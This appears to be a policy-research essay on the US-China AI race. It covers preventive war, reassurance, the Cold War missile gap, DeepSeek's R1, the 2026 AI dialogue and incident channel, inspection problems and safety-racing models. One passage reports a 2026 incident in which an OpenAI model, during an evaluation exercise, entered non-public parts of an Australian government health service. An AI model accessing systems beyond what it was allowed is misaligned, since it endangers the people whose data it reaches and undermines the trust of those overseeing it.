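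All these games share some weaknesses. The designers decide how powerful the AI is and how well sabotage works, though nobody knows either. Players can gamble with a country's survival without facing real consequences. The RAND exercises also focused on what Washington should do, so they provide little evidence about Beijing's decision, which matters just as much. Replacing the missing players with AI models wouldn't solve this. In a study published in 2024, Stanford researchers ran a fictional US-China crisis with 214 national security experts and then with language models. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts in many individual decisions.

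### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

A rival has less reason to attack if it believes that the leader won't use its advantage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade other countries of this. They worry that a government might use a decisive advantage to destroy another state's independence, which they call trampling. Two changes could undermine a promise not to trample. AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties for breaking a promise no longer matter, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. American intentions could also change, either because new people take office or because those already there find that they like being dominant.

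A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a loss, or the risk of one. Patell and Guest describe four ways to do this. The state can take the loss immediately, commit itself to taking it in instalments, or take a loss now that it can partly recover later. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. The standard example is a public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, because a government that broke it would lose its reputation.

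The penalty for breaking a pledge of restraint may be too small to matter. An aggressive government could make the same pledge as a peaceful one, wait until it was dominant, and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to trust it next time, but a state that had overpowered all its rivals wouldn't need their trust.

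Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible whatever a later government wanted. They discuss measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who can authorise war. Other ideas are more speculative because they partly depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until a promise has been kept.

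Their hardest case is a rival that is certain the United States, and nobody else, will get powerful new capabilities. Credible restraint is then very difficult and might need technical breakthroughs as well as a large government effort. It becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others.

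For example, suppose a rival would go to war over a 5% risk of being trampled, and it puts these three probabilities at 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before it. The total risk is then 6%, so it attacks. If American promises reduce the third probability to 10%, the total falls to 2% and the rival holds back. But if the rival is certain of the first two, the same promises only reduce the total from 30% to 10%, and it still attacks. Reassurance therefore works best early, while the rival is still unsure, but that is also when a government sees the least need to offer it.

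In a 2025 article with Adam Khoja, which Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks takes a harder line, saying that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Judging by the numbers above, this standard seems too high. A rival that doesn't fully trust the United States could still decide not to attack if it thinks the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of a war.

Other researchers at RAND would rely less on promises. Mazarr proposes replacing threats with mutual restraint and assurance, and adding resilience so that each side could cope if the other gained an advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mainly on resilience. It calls for the United States to prepare for AI-enabled military threats and avoid strategic disaster however AGI develops, rather than try to win the race or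 slow it down. A state can do most of this alone and without knowing what its rival is building, which none of the other proposals allows. The preparations could still alarm the rival if they included anything like a shield against nuclear missiles.

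## Why do states sometimes ignore a shift, or react to one that is not there?

Many shifts in power bring no response that outsiders can see. Governments also sometimes spend heavily to counter a gain that their rival hasn't made, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Explaining either mistake requires knowing what officials could see and what they were willing to believe.

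### Why a government might do nothing

A government may ignore a shift because it has not noticed it. The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, came years before the CIA expected it. A government usually changes its policy once it learns of the shift. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

A government may also see the shift clearly but think it matters little, which was Robert Johnson's view of the Chinese bomb in 1963. The sign is that it has an accurate intelligence estimate but doesn't change its plans or budgets, even where a response would be cheap. Or the government may expect to catch up soon, as British leaders did when Germany rearmed in the mid-1930s. It will then be funding its own programme, and should become alarmed if that programme falls behind schedule.

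Finally, a state may not respond because every available option looks worse than the shift itself. If so, the archives should show that officials studied options and rejected them, as American officials did in 1964 with an attack on China. They were willing to reconsider if war broke out anyway, which suggests that fear of starting a war restrained them at least as much as indifference did.

These explanations can overlap, and telling them apart usually requires internal papers that stay secret for decades. Public statements are poor evidence, because a government that is frightened or quietly preparing has reason to sound calm. In September 1946, a year into his own crash programme to build an atomic bomb, Stalin told a British journalist that such bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

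Outsiders can sometimes detect secret preparations by noticing that normal activity has stopped. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. With AI, large purchases of chips and electricity are weak evidence of such preparations, because companies would make them for commercial reasons anyway. Stronger evidence would be leading researchers ceasing to publish or travel, or a government taking chips away from commercial customers.

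### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. In December an American rocket carrying a satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. Premier Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

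*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) reports that the Soviet Union actually had four ICBM launchers in mid-1960 and still had four a year later. Its first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good space rocket but a clumsy weapon, because its supercooled propellant could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed huge launch facilities. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile.

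American analysts could detect the tests but could not find missiles in the field. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. With little evidence of what the Soviet Union was building, they relied on assumptions. They took the continued testing of the SS-6 as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. For the February 1960 estimate, they based the low figures on what one factory could produce and the high figures on what two could produce.

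| Date of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 (actually 4) | Air Force figure | Launchers in mid-1963 (actually 91) | Air Force figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

These figures come from Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and, for September 1961, the U.S. Department of State's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The agencies could not agree on a common forecast in August 1960, so the main figures for that month are the CIA's. The Army and Navy expected only 50 launchers by mid-1961, and by June 1961 they had cut their estimate to "a few".

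Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. It would have received much of the money to counter that threat. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money, so they had an interest in giving lower figures. When searches found no missiles, the Air Force argued that the searchers were missing them, and Soviet secrecy made this hard to disprove.

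### How satellites corrected the estimate

U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, ending the flights. That August, the first successful satellite in the American Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The satellite pictures increasingly supported his report, which was not enough to settle the matter by itself.

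By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the regions where ICBMs were most likely to be. They knew of five confirmed or possible sites and thought perhaps one was operational.

Photographs of part of a country can rule out a large missile force much more easily than a small one. Suppose the Soviet Union had 120 working launchers in 15 groups of eight, scattered at random, and satellites had photographed half the country. The chance of finding no more than one group would be about 1 in 2,000. With 48 launchers in six groups, it would be about 1 in 9. The photographs were therefore strong evidence against the Air Force's June figure of at least 120, but weaker evidence against its September figure of 50.

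The September forecast for 1963 proved accurate. But all these figures covered only missiles that could reach the United States. The same analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe.

### What the United States had built meanwhile

After Sputnik, the US government funded new science and engineering studies and increased financial aid for college students. It also began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The first American ICBMs entered service in 1959. By 1961, and probably from 1959, the missile gap was in America's favour. The United States kept building after its analysts corrected their estimate of the gap, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs.

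In Richardson's equations each side reacts to its rival's arms, but a real government can react only to its estimate of them. A government that wrongly believes its rival is ahead can therefore build up its own arms, which then gives the rival something to fear. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority. A year later Khrushchev tried to base medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs.

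President Eisenhower had approved the satellite programme in February 1958 and was paying for several new types of missile, but he resisted demands for an even larger effort, and his critics took this for complacency. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Eisenhower found it hard to defend himself because the U-2 flights were secret. The flights had not settled whether the gap existed, so his calm was partly a judgement that turned out to be right. In 1963 Kennedy, by then president, asked McGeorge Bundy for a history of how the mistake had happened.

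### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and had said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

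As with Sputnik in 1957, a rival had publicly done something difficult, and many Americans concluded more from it than it showed. The $5.6 million figure left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it was not comparable with American companies' total spending. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 appeared. R1 did show that a Chinese company could follow the American leaders within months despite limits on chip sales. Anyone could also test R1, which was not true of Khrushchev's missiles.

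President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed course that summer. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST. The evaluations were probably the most useful response, because they gave officials better evidence than a company's own figures and a fall in share prices.

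Beijing treated R1 as a success to build on. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. In March the government announced a state-backed fund that it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly could no longer travel abroad freely, which may be a sign that Beijing was also preparing in less public ways.

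Later tests did not support the fear that the United States had lost its lead. CAISI's first evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the best American models. It also saw more Chinese companies building strong models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro still trailed the best American models in April 2026.

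CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but Epoch AI's index also shows Chinese models trailing since 2023. R1 did not end that pattern. The fear about chips was also mistaken, since Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July 2025. The alarm was more justified as a warning that an American lead would be short and that export controls would not stop China from following.

### Do leaders think superintelligence is science fiction?

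In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence runs three risks: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make preventive war less likely, because a government won't risk war to stop something it doesn't believe in, but it would also lead leaders to underestimate the danger of losing control.

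Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. For example, viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare later became a real danger.

They also suspect that Americans are reacting to a race that China has not entered. They argue that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that much of the lobbying based on a race comes from American technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile estimates fit this description well. But Stalin's programme shows that a state can be racing even when its public behaviour does not suggest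 it.

Trump's statements in September 2026 only partly fit the paper's prediction. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he said people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he soon went further. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September he called the danger a hoax, but also predicted that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and promised to "only encourage" AI or superintelligence.

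The president was dismissing the danger of superintelligence while welcoming the prize. That combination is worse than the general disbelief that Rendall and colleagues describe, because it weakens precautions and also gives a rival more reason to fear that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage. But a social media post may reveal little about what a president really expects. In the same post, he said that law enforcement could "rein things in". His government had also restricted two Anthropic models in June over a cyber risk that researchers had demonstrated, which supports the view that leaders respond to concrete evidence.

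Other American politicians gave different reasons for caution about regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but thought that emergency legislation would lose the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that they should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but added: "I don't see what you see in the lab." MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes him accusing them of worrying about their legal liability. His problem resembles that of the senators who heard the missile estimates, because the people with the best information also had their own interests.

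Xi publicly raised the issue of human control over AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how humans could get along with thinking machines (Xinhua, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). He also said that AI must always remain under human control and urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. None of this shows that Xi expects superintelligence soon, though he would have good reason not to say so if he did.

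Nuclear weapons would give even a leader who believes in superintelligence a strong reason not to launch a preventive attack, so the absence of one doesn't show that either leader disbelieves in it. If disbelief helps prevent war, one public demonstration as startling as Sputnik could end the peace.

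## When do rivals negotiate, and what have the United States and China agreed?

Two rivals will agree to limit a technology only if both expect to be better off with the limit. That is difficult when one is ahead. The leader may refuse a limit that would stop it from extending its lead, and the other may refuse one that would make its disadvantage permanent. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they set no limit on what either may build.

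### Why both sides may refuse a limit

American and Soviet negotiators ran into both problems in 1970, over missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States had been testing them since 1968 and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union had not tested any. The Americans proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections. That ban would have kept the Soviet Union from developing the technology. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, so that they could catch up. Neither side accepted the other's plan. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads than American ones. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

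Two states can fail to agree on a limit, just as they can fail to reach a bargain that avoids war, because they disagree about what would happen without it. Suppose they will divide the benefits of a technology, worth 100. The leader expects to get 65 if they compete, but the laggard expects the leader to get only 50. Each would lose 4 by competing. The leader will then reject any agreement that gives it less than 61, and the laggard will reject any that gives the leader more than 54. An agreement is possible only if the difference between their forecasts is no larger than their combined losses from competing. Here the forecasts differ by 15 and the combined losses are 8, so the two states can't agree.

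Rough parity can help by bringing the forecasts closer together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. A shared danger helps by making competition more harmful to both. If competing left each state 10 worse off in the example, perhaps because it made a catastrophic accident more likely, they could agree to give the leader any share between 55 and 60, even though their forecasts still differed. A frightening crisis can have the same effect by making both governments realize at once that they had underestimated the danger, but their fear may fade before they have negotiated anything.

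A laggard may also accept an inferior position if it gets something in return, as Japan did in 1922 when it won limits on Pacific fortifications. Washington could offer Beijing advanced chips in exchange for limits on models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the connection between AI talks and chip controls as an issue the two governments still have to settle.

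### Why inspections can reveal too much

Two states may both want to limit their arms but have no safe way to verify compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to prove that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack that state. If no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, the two sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

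In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed many of those services' buildings. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even when he had few banned weapons left to hide.

Satellites made the problem easier in 1972 because the United States could use them to count missile launchers without anyone entering a Soviet base. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside each missile, which is partly why the agreement limited launchers but not warheads.

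An agreement not to train AI models above a certain capability would be more like a limit on warheads. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use. This would show how much computing the centre could do, but not what it was training. To confirm what an American company was training, a Chinese inspector would need to examine its code, training data or model weights. The code could show how the company gets better results from the same chips, and the inspector could copy the weights. The inspector would also learn how the site was protected, which would be useful for sabotage.

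Cyber weapons are even harder to verify, because a state that showed its zero-day vulnerabilities to an inspector would lose the use of them and could never prove that it had shown them all.

Some researchers hope to make AI inspections less revealing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a short code computed from the weights they are working on. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and check that these codes matched the training runs the company had declared, while the company kept the weights confidential. But both governments would have to trust the chips, and Beijing may not trust American ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them.

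### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war, and they communicated slowly. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Premier Khrushchev. On 28 October he had his decision to withdraw the missiles broadcast on Moscow radio, partly to save time. In return, President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

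On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a hotline, a teleprinter link that opened at the end of August. The memorandum specified the equipment and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and each government undertook to deliver messages to its leader promptly. American negotiators had proposed better emergency communications in April 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis showed both leaders why they needed them.

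The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was a larger step. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, partly because fallout was contaminating milk and children's teeth in many countries. They could not agree how to check a complete ban, since distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. After the Cuban crisis, the United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected inspectors of spying, offered no more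 than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

Fear of nuclear war had therefore made both governments more willing to agree, but it had not made inspections safer for the Soviet Union. The treaty also left the competition largely intact. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, though the later tests were all underground. China was still developing its first bomb and refused to sign a treaty that would have made this harder. The Soviet Union, which had backed down when it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, built about 1,500 land-based launchers over the next decade.

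### From Geneva to the September summit

The United States and China first agreed to hold official talks on AI when Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University. Brookings describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States concentrated on the risks of the technology.

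In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the official AI dialogue did not resume after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

American interest returned in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing. Another person quoted there had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue, but said it showed no interest until "the past few weeks". After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that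 Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The talks began four months later. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described a planned meeting devoted exclusively to AI, the first under Trump's second administration. The discussion that followed, on 20 September in New York, was part of wider trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry later called it the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation arrangement, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (第一财经, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

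Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, a channel for communicating about incidents, and a plan for officials to hold the next session by or in November.

The American and Chinese accounts use different names for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump prefers this term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the dialogue to systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese list, published as Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses only the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The AI agreement is the seventh of its eight points.

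Washington was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The country that is ahead usually gives this reason for refusing a limit. The reason would be weaker if Trump expected China to catch up soon anyway, or if he thought competing was much more dangerous.

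Xinhua also reported that the two countries' armed forces had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This separate agreement concerned military crises in general. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the two sides were still negotiating it on 15 November and that disagreements within the US government had slowed the talks.

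### What happened in November?

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI under human control. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention testing or human control, so these were American expectations and not yet a joint programme.

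Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the signing of a military memorandum.

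Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase is Trump's description of the conversation and does not appear in the Chinese account. No published text attaches a test, a limit or a deadline to it. The exact wording is also uncertain, because some of BigGo Finance's quotations may have passed through another language. It quotes Trump telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, while Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes "insatiable appetite". On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

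The day after the meeting, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He said that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement he described covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account mentions only Xi's general call for human control. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major or how closely a person has to be involved, so a commander who approves a long list of targets after a few seconds' thought might satisfy the agreement. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers cyberattacks.

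There is no public sign that the November session of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor the report of his comments afterwards mentions a session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

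### What would happen after an alert?

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement, but neither government has said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what either side must do after receiving an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that "incident" had not been defined, and Bessent did not define it in his November speech.

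The original hotline had no precise threshold either, as its memorandum specified only that it was for emergencies. The two leaders it connected could decide for themselves when to use it, but an alert system requires officials to recognise an incident and pass on the news quickly, perhaps before anyone has told the president.

A better model is the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, nine years after the Cuban crisis. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems if the interference might lead to war, and to announce some missile tests in advance.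 The agreement named the hotline as the main way to send urgent messages.

A similar list for AI would be harder to write. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have seen an American intrusion, while Washington might have seen a minor accident because OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

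An alert might not convince the rival, because a government that had really attacked could blame a runaway model. The rival would want evidence, such as the model's instructions and a record of what it did. That evidence might reveal how the model works or which software flaws it used, which is the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that the two countries need shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

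Private companies create another difficulty. A nuclear accident involves a government's own weapon, but a private laboratory may notice an AI incident weeks before any official does. An American promise to alert Beijing promptly does little good if American companies don't have to alert Washington promptly, and the same applies to a Chinese promise to alert Washington.

### Fear or convenience?

The best evidence that fear brought the two governments together is that the Trump administration took up AI talks with China within weeks of the Mythos announcement, after showing little interest in them for more than a year. The officials who attributed the change to fear may have wanted to make their policy look prudent, but the timing supports them. The choice of subject also supports them, because a government worried about losing control of an AI system, or about a rival misreading an accident,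 would want an incident channel.

Fear of Mythos explains Beijing's behaviour less well. China had agreed to an AI dialogue in 2023, long before the model existed, and had its own reasons for wanting regular talks with Washington. Its officials were privately alarmed about American models by August, but Xi had already agreed to the talks.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it was afraid of losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. But the leaders had agreed to the dialogue in May, so those partnerships can't explain it. American tests also still showed a US lead, though officials may have worried about how long it would last.

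There is stronger evidence that the talks required little of either side. Neither government gave up a model, a chip or a cyber weapon, or let the other inspect anything. Washington even announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, which is plausible because the agreement restricts neither side's ability to compete. Both presidents could also present the talks as a success. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the September summit, though some experts valued the working groups because they could keep problems from escalating.

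Washington probably wanted to talk because it was afraid, and the two sides could probably agree so quickly because the agreement required little of either. In terms of the numerical example, both governments may have raised their estimate of the damage from competing, but not by enough to accept a limit. Mythos was alarming, but it did not bring them close to war, as the Cuban missile crisis did the United States and the Soviet Union, and even that crisis produced no limit that required inspectors.

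An agreement can be useful even if neither side gives up much to make it. The hotline restricted no weapons, but it helped in 1967 because the teleprinters were already installed and staffed. Using the AI channel will involve some sacrifice, because an honest alert could embarrass a leading company and reveal its models' capabilities to a rival. If Washington or Beijing sends an alert anyway, that will be better evidence of a shared fear than anything the two presidents have announced.

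## Does rivalry lead developers to spend less on safety?

The agreements of 2026 leave American and Chinese developers free to work as fast as they like. Testing a model and fixing its faults before release takes time and computing power, so a developer that skips some of this work can finish sooner. Economists and political scientists have built several models of that choice, and in most of them rivals accept more danger than they would if they could slow down together. The results differ on whether a sudden shift in capability makes this worse.

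### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

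Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will overtake if:

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without losing the race, and it has no reason to go lower. Its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

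With enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing. If the gap is 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The laggard never wins in this model, but the leader lowers its safety because the laggard could otherwise overtake it by lowering its own.

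The original paper gives the same formula but doesn't work through the laggard's choice, stating only that the laggard's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same result as a special case of a more general model.

Disaster is therefore more likely when a laggard catches up than when a leader pulls away. If the gap starts at 0.2, a gain of 0.15 by the laggard raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%, while the same gain by the leader lowers it to 30%. On this reasoning, one would expect American developers to have become more careful after Claude Mythos in April 2026 and less careful after Kimi K3 in July.

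That conclusion is limited because the model compares separate races with different gaps and does not follow one race over time. The model also measures the gap in units of safety, so a gap of 0.2 means the laggard must accept 20 percentage points more risk than the leader to catch up. Nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead into those units.

A breakthrough that widens the gap may also raise enmity, which can lower the leader's safety despite the longer lead. For example, if the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3 but both sides are so frightened that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

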